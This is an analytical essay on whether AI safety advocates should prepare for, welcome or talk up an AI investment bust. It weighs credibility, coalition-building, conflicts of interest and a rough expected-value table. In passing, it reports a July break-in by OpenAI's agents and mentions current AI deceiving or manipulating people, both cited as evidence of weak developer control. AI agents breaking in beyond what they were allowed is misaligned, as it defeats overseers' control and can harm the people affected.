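Anger at the companies could also spread to anyone who describes AI in similar terms. Jarvis, a journalist who welcomed the election result, objected to Politico's headline because he thinks the real doomers are AI executives who claim their own technology could destroy humanity and ask to be trusted with it. On this view, the warnings are part of the companies' sales pitch, so a bust would discredit both, even though many people who warn about AI have never worked for an AI company and want to restrict every such company.

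The episode that did most to feed this suspicion in late 2026 was a false rumor, unrelated to falling share prices. At the end of November, word spread that unpublished AI research had broken RSA, the encryption method that protects much of online banking. Governments issued statements, and some people filled water jugs. The research was actually about a possible weakness in a different, future method, which only an impossibly large quantum computer could exploit. In a New York Times essay that Parekh summarizes, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci criticized Anthropic for staying silent while the panic grew and its shares rose. She said she couldn't prove that AI companies create such panics, only that they profit from them.

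Tufekci still wants regulation, including audits, liability and access for independent researchers. Like Burry, she complains that the leading companies' proposals would mainly hurt their competitors. Her essay suggests that a false alarm can damage trust during a boom as well as after a bust, and perhaps more directly. After a crash, people have to infer that the experts were wrong, but here they could compare a specific fear with what the paper contained.

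### If the money returns before the trust does

Lost credibility would do the most harm if the bust were short and scaling then picked up again. It would do the least if AI progress stayed slow for a long time, because advocates would have years to rebuild their reputations and the danger would be further away.

Suppose investors return after a year but legislators go on treating AI as a failed fad for another year. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.5 months once growth resumes, it would become about eleven times as long during that second year. Legislators would then have to start from the beginning. Even without a bust to interrupt the process, the European Union took more than three years to get its AI Act from a proposal to a law in force.

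The second round of warnings would also be harder to believe than the first, because the same people would be saying much the same thing to an audience that thought it had already seen them proved wrong. Fewer people might be giving the warnings, too. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a bust, funders and journalists would move on and talented young people would be put off the field.

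The main problem with Leicht's advice to keep quiet is that advocates would return when public discussion of AI picked up, which would probably happen because AI was already advancing quickly. In autumn 2026 lenders came back within about two months. An advocate who had gone quiet in mid-October would have missed the election and might have missed the start of work on new bills. Leicht's advice makes more sense for a person than for a movement. Someone who confidently predicted that AI shares would keep rising is not the best person to warn about AI risk after they crash, but others still need to monitor the models and report what they find.

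### What advocates can do before a crash

Advocates can most simply protect their credibility by making claims that would remain true if share prices halved. If they argue that AI must be about to transform the world because companies are spending trillions on it, opponents could easily dismiss that argument if the spending stopped. By contrast, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents shows that developers already struggle to control their models, and it would remain evidence of this even if OpenAI lost much of its value.

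*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* similarly recommends pointing to cases where current AI deceives or manipulates people, and working more closely with researchers who study AI's present harms. This would give advocates allies, as well as evidence that doesn't depend on forecasts. But it could lead legislators to think that fixing today's chatbots is enough, so advocates would still have to explain why the same faults could become much more dangerous in a more capable system.

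Advocates can also say in advance what would change their minds. For example, they might say they would expect dangerous AI much later if the time horizon took more than a year to double while compute was still growing. If a crash came and the time horizon kept doubling every few months, they could point to a test they had chosen beforehand. If the models stalled, they could admit it and explain what they had missed, which would do more for their credibility than silence. The same post recommends that researchers respond to a stall by working out why language models fell short, so that they can judge the next approach better.

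It also helps to say publicly that AI shares could crash without AI progress stopping. Leicht warns that such hedging encourages people who think AI is all hype. That is a fair objection once prices are falling and people are looking for signs of panic, but it applies less to someone who says it while prices are high, when there is no fall to excuse.

Laws can be written so that legislators don't have to trust anyone's forecast to vote for them, including forecasts by people whom a crash has just embarrassed. The fifth principle in Amodei's proposal, for example, would take effect only once models passed certain capability thresholds. A legislator who believes that AI has stalled should expect such a rule to restrict nobody, and so would have little reason to oppose it. The thresholds would still be hard to set, and companies would have to pay for testing.

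## Whether safety advocates should welcome or encourage talk of an AI bubble

Safety advocates have good reason to prepare for an AI bust but little reason to try to cause one. Preparation helps whatever causes the bust, but a campaign to talk the market down helps only if it causes a fall that would not otherwise have happened. Such a campaign can also damage advocates' credibility, even if it has no effect on the market.

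Arguments about this often run together four acts that a person can do separately:

- Expecting a bust means thinking that AI investment will probably collapse.
- Being glad of a bust means thinking that the world would be better off for it.
- Preparing for a bust means deciding in advance what to do if one happens, for example by drafting laws or setting money aside.
- Trying to bring one about means promoting the claim that AI is a bubble so that investors will withdraw.

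Expecting an AI bust is different from welcoming one, and an investor can expect a bust while dreading it. A safety advocate who is glad of slower AI progress can still be sorry for people who lose their jobs. Someone who says AI shares are overpriced because that is their view is only making a forecast, even if the remark moves prices, but saying it to influence investors is an attempt to cause a bust.

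### The case for being ready

Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns to restrict AI companies, made the fullest case for preparation in *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), a series of forum posts signed "Remmelt". In the opening post, Ellen calls a crash the best chance to restrict AI. Ellen argues that when funding runs short, executives are distracted and lose political influence, journalists criticize companies they used to admire, and the public gets angry about the waste. For a short time, groups that the companies could normally outspend might win lasting restrictions. Ellen thinks this makes preparation worthwhile even for people who consider a crash unlikely.

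The main alternative is to wait for a warning shot, meaning an accident or near-disaster that frightens governments into acting. *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, also by Ellen, gives reasons not to rely on one. Nobody knows when it would come, and AI would already have to be capable of enormous harm for it to be convincing. Even then, companies might still find backers for supposedly safer versions, and governments might not react sensibly. Ellen would rather campaign while the industry is short of money than after it has AI that can act on its own.

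The restrictions Ellen has in mind include limits on compute, limits on collecting training data, worker protections and product liability. Artists, environmentalists, exploited workers and experts on disinformation could all support some of these without believing that AI might cause human extinction. That matters because Ellen expects that after a crash the public will ridicule warnings about powerful AI, which would make laws aimed specifically at such AI harder to pass. In a 2024 forum discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Ellen also suggested premarket approval. Developers would have to design each model for uses stated in advance, and independent auditors would check the safety tests.

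Ellen thinks the AI safety community is badly placed to lead such a campaign. It has focused on advising companies and governments from the inside, has few people who can build alliances between groups that dislike each other, and has no training in civil disobedience. Ellen therefore wants donors to fund organizers outside the community before a crash, because coalitions take a long time to build.

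Commenters on the post doubted that a crash would create much of an opportunity. They said a failing developer would probably be bought, customers would keep using AI, and the technology giants would survive. One pointed out that compute would become cheap. Ellen agreed, and worried that researchers with cheap chips and no pressure to ship products might invent more efficient kinds of AI. Ellen also agreed that a crash would not deter the companies by itself.

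The opportunity may also have narrowed since Ellen wrote. According to the series, society would be locked into a path toward extinction if corporations began earning billions from large models, which they now do. Still, a coalition that agrees on a bill in advance loses little if the crash never comes, and much of the bill would be useful anyway.

### From preparing for a crash to causing one

Someone who accepts the argument in Ellen's posts could easily conclude that safety advocates should talk the market down, though the posts do not propose this. If a crash is the best opportunity to restrict AI, and the opportunity shrinks as AI becomes more capable, then an early crash is better than a late one. Leicht thinks mere talk of a bubble could cause a crash, by weakening political support for AI and by prompting investors who don't really believe in AI to protect their gains.

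On this argument, an advocate who thinks AI shares are overpriced could give safety research more time just by saying so publicly and repeatedly, without the need for legislation or international agreement. Anyone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would find it hard to dismiss the idea merely because investors would lose money.

The people who come closest to running such a campaign have other aims. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a group that opposes monopolies, wants policymakers to stop repeating the AI industry's claims. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, he argues that language models produce plausible text with no regard for whether it is true, and that AI agents are just such models linked together. He says AI has produced no measurable gain in productivity across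 the economy, and that many companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He therefore sees the bubble as the danger to workers. He also argues that politicians who accept that AI is about to transform the world have already let the industry set the terms of the debate.

Scherer's account of the technology is out of date. He cites a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers. He has more support on the wider economy, since Jason Furman in November called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". His financial argument doesn't depend on either point. Many data-center loans come due within a few years, so a crash could happen merely because AI earned money more slowly than investors expected.

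The AI Now Institute objects mainly to public money going to AI companies. Its report *Artificial Power*, as summarized in the institute's *What's the real cost of chasing AGI*, calls it a "myth" that these companies are too big to fail and says they get government support despite shaky business models. In its *AI is costing jobs, but not always the way you think*, Sarah Myers West says companies are spending so much on "one really big bet" that they neglect other things, including their staff. Someone could accept all of this and still want subsidies to end in an orderly way, without a crash.

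In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, the software engineer Stephen Diehl hopes for a crash for the sake of the software industry. He expects bankrupt companies to leave cheap data centers behind, as the dot-com crash left cheap fiber-optic cable. Small teams could then build efficient models for particular jobs, and nobody would spend heavily on artificial general intelligence. Safety advocates might like the shift away from general intelligence. But Diehl also expects a crash to help more groups build capable models cheaply, which would make AI harder to regulate.

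*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that optimism about AI capabilities within effective altruism (EA) is helping to drive AI investment. EA is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The post expresses the hope that a crash would make members reconsider. One of its examples mocks Dario Amodei for predicting that AI would soon write 90% of code, but that prediction now looks early more than foolish. Still, if the post is right about investment, safety advocates have been helping to increase AI investment for years, which is the effect they would least want.

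### Whether advocates would mean it

Many safety advocates think people underestimate AI, so it would be dishonest for them to call it a bubble. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) writes that the investment advice he has received from people he knows who worry about AI safety has been "mostly *bullish*". They told him to buy Nvidia shares, take a job at Anthropic for the stock, or buy options that pay off if the whole market rises sharply. They expect AI to transform the economy and also think it might kill everyone. To an investor, the first belief matters more, and its opposite is "it's all a bubble".

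Yglesias was answering the economist Tyler Cowen. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe should bet against the market by buying puts, options that gain value when prices fall. He suggests that people who refuse may not believe their own warnings. But a put is worth nothing to someone who dies in the catastrophe, and it loses money if AI succeeds for several years first.

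Defenders of bubble talk would reply that some advocates think AI shares are overpriced, and have every right to say so. Leopold Aschenbrenner shows that someone can hold that view of some AI shares and still expect powerful AI. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, and then started a hedge fund based on his forecast of rapid AI progress. In early 2026 the fund held puts covering $8.46 billion of shares in AI chip companies while it owned companies that host AI data centers, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). (The fund would have paid much less than that for the puts, and may have bought them partly as insurance.) The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* reports that by July the fund had invested heavily in data-center builders and some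 chipmakers, and that it lost about $35 billion in two weeks. Expecting powerful AI evidently doesn't settle which AI shares are worth their price, or when.

The reply applies only to advocates who have looked at the companies and reached that conclusion, not to someone who privately holds Nvidia shares, expects superintelligence by 2028, and publicly calls AI a bubble because it might frighten lenders.

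### Whether the message defeats itself

A second objection is that advocates can't call AI a bubble and also call it powerful enough to be dangerous. Strictly speaking, the two claims are compatible. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that powerful AI need not be profitable for its makers.

Encouraging talk of a bubble is difficult in practice because the people who argue most effectively that AI is a bubble often do so to discredit warnings about extinction. Scherer criticizes Senator Sanders for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and says such prophecies distract policymakers from the bubble. An advocate who amplified Scherer's essay would be spreading an attack on their own cause. Ellen proposes letting other groups lead and asking for rules that don't depend on any forecast about AI. That could produce useful rules, such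 as compute limits, but those groups would have no reason to insist on provisions that matter only if AI becomes very powerful.

### Who would pay for a crash

Workers and savers would bear much of the loss. Scherer notes that the eight most valuable American companies, all deeply invested in AI, make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500. A worker with $100,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 index fund has almost $40,000 in those companies and would lose nearly $20,000 if their shares halved, even if no other share fell. Scherer adds that the Trump administration has removed rules that kept workers' retirement accounts out of private funds, which lend to data centers.

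Two arguments for bursting the bubble have some force, but neither justifies causing a crash on purpose. The first is that the bubble will burst anyway, and waiting only lets it grow. But with another two years from their lenders, some indebted companies might earn enough to repay their debts. The second draws on Yglesias's warning against assuming that everything spent on AI would otherwise go unspent, since workers and materials can move to other uses. But workers need time to find new jobs. A sudden crash would also hurt Ellen's campaign, because people worried about their rent have less time and money for politics.

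A deliberate pause could cost savers as much as a bond market panic set off by safety advocates. But legislators would have to vote for the pause in public and defend it at the next election, and they could compensate the people who lost out. Voters could not hold an anonymous group of advocates accountable in this way.

### Advocates with money at stake

Any advocate who talks about AI share prices may have a financial interest in them, and the largest interests now favor high prices. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the co-founders' pledge to charity was worth $112 billion at the price in Anthropic's stock-market listing. If the share price halved, the pledge would lose $56 billion in value. Many employees also plan to donate. A safety group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to keep quiet about a bubble.

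*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that these donors can influence the field without conspiring, because their shared friends, advisers, sources of information and interest in Anthropic's success may be enough to steer their grants in similar directions. The post concedes that employees may also fund the company's critics, as some people in the drug industry do. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, already describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

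Ellen had the opposite interest, on a much smaller scale. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes Ellen's bet of $5,000 against $25,000 from a forecaster named Marcus that the market would crash by the end of 2026. Ellen would win if at least two of three things happened: OpenAI's annual revenue fell below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's fell below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Ellen later put the chance of winning at one in eight, for an expected loss of $1,250. The bet is now almost certainly lost, because Anthropic earned more than 40 times its yearly threshold in a single quarter. Even so, it was sensible preparation, because Ellen planned to give any winnings to a movement organizer, and the money would have arrived just when the campaign needed it.

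Advocates with investments can point out that critics will object whatever they do. If they bet against AI shares, they seem to be talking prices down for profit, and if they don't, Cowen doubts that they mean what they say. Almost everyone with a pension owns some AI shares. Disclosing their investments answers most of these objections, but it doesn't excuse false statements. In the United States, spreading false claims about a company while betting against its shares can be securities fraud.

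Some people remove the conflict of interest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. This protects him from Michael Burry's charge that the developers' warnings help to sell their shares.

### What a campaign could gain

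A rough calculation shows what a campaign would need to achieve. Let *p* be the chance that it causes a slowdown that would not otherwise have happened, and *m* the number of months gained if it does. Let *q* be the amount by which lost credibility reduces the chance of a good pacing law. If such a law would gain a year, like Larsen and Dean's cap, the expected result in months is

*p* × *m* − *q* × 12

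The table's starting assumptions are a 0.5% chance of causing a slowdown, a gain of six months (roughly how much time developers would lose if they got only half the compute they expected), and a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of a law. Each month is 30 days.

| Assumptions | *p* | *m* | *q* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.5% | 6 | 1 point | 0.9 days | 3.6 days | −2.7 days |
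| A bust twice as long | 0.5% | 12 | 1 point | 1.8 days | 3.6 days | −1.8 days |
| Talk ten times as influential | 5% | 6 | 1 point | 9 days | 3.6 days | +5.4 days |
| Talk ten times as influential, five times the credibility lost | 5% | 6 | 5 points | 9 days | 18 days | −9 days |
| Almost no credibility lost | 0.5% | 6 | 0.1 points | 0.9 days | 0.4 days | +0.5 days |

These inputs are guesses, but with them the decision for most advocates depends on their chance of causing a shortage. Doubling the length of the bust does not make the campaign worthwhile, whereas a tenfold increase in the campaign's influence does. The chance of causing a shortage is also more uncertain than the benefit. It could be 5% or one in ten thousand, while a temporary shortage would probably gain between one month and a year. The smaller the chance, the less credibility is worth risking on the campaign.

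The effect of safety advocates' talk on the market is probably very small. Sam Altman's talk of a bubble in 2025 did not stop AI borrowing from more than doubling the next year, and even the September calls for a slowdown barely moved the S&P 500. Leicht may be right that talk can start a correction, but thousands of analysts, executives and journalists are already talking about a bubble, and one more person adds little. The few people influential enough to move the market also have the most credibility to lose, as in the fourth row.

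The formula leaves out Ellen's main point, that a crash would make restrictions easier to pass. Suppose a crash raised the chance of a law by 50 percentage points, which is very optimistic. Under the starting guess, this would add only another 0.9 days, because the campaign has only a 0.5% chance of causing the crash. Preparation doesn't depend on causing one. If there is a 20% chance of a crash from any cause, and preparation would then raise the chance of a law by five percentage points, it is worth 3.6 days, with almost no loss of credibility. The formula also treats a month gained through a bust as equal to a month gained through a law, and ignores savers' losses, both of which make the campaign look better than it is.

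### What an advocate can honestly say about AI finance

Safety advocates can discuss the risks in AI finance without claiming to know when prices will fall. They can point out that many data centers depend on borrowed money and on revenue that nobody has earned yet, and that ordinary savers bear much of the risk through index funds. Lenders could lose heavily while AI kept improving, and a crash would not make existing models safer. Advocates can also argue, as AI Now does, that companies should not get public guarantees without public obligations, and add that those obligations should include safety testing.

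Other claims go further than the evidence, such as that language models are useless or that every developer always loses money. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody can confidently predict when a crash will happen. In August 2024, Ellen thought a large, lasting fall in AI investment within five years was at least 80% likely, but AI companies have since raised record sums.

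Advocates can ask whether they would still make a claim if they knew it would not affect share prices. Someone who warns about pension funds because pensioners could be hurt would still give the warning. When a reporter asks whether AI is a bubble, an advocate could say that lenders may well lose money on data centers, that the models would be just as dangerous afterward, and that some of the advocate's own funding comes from people who own Anthropic shares.
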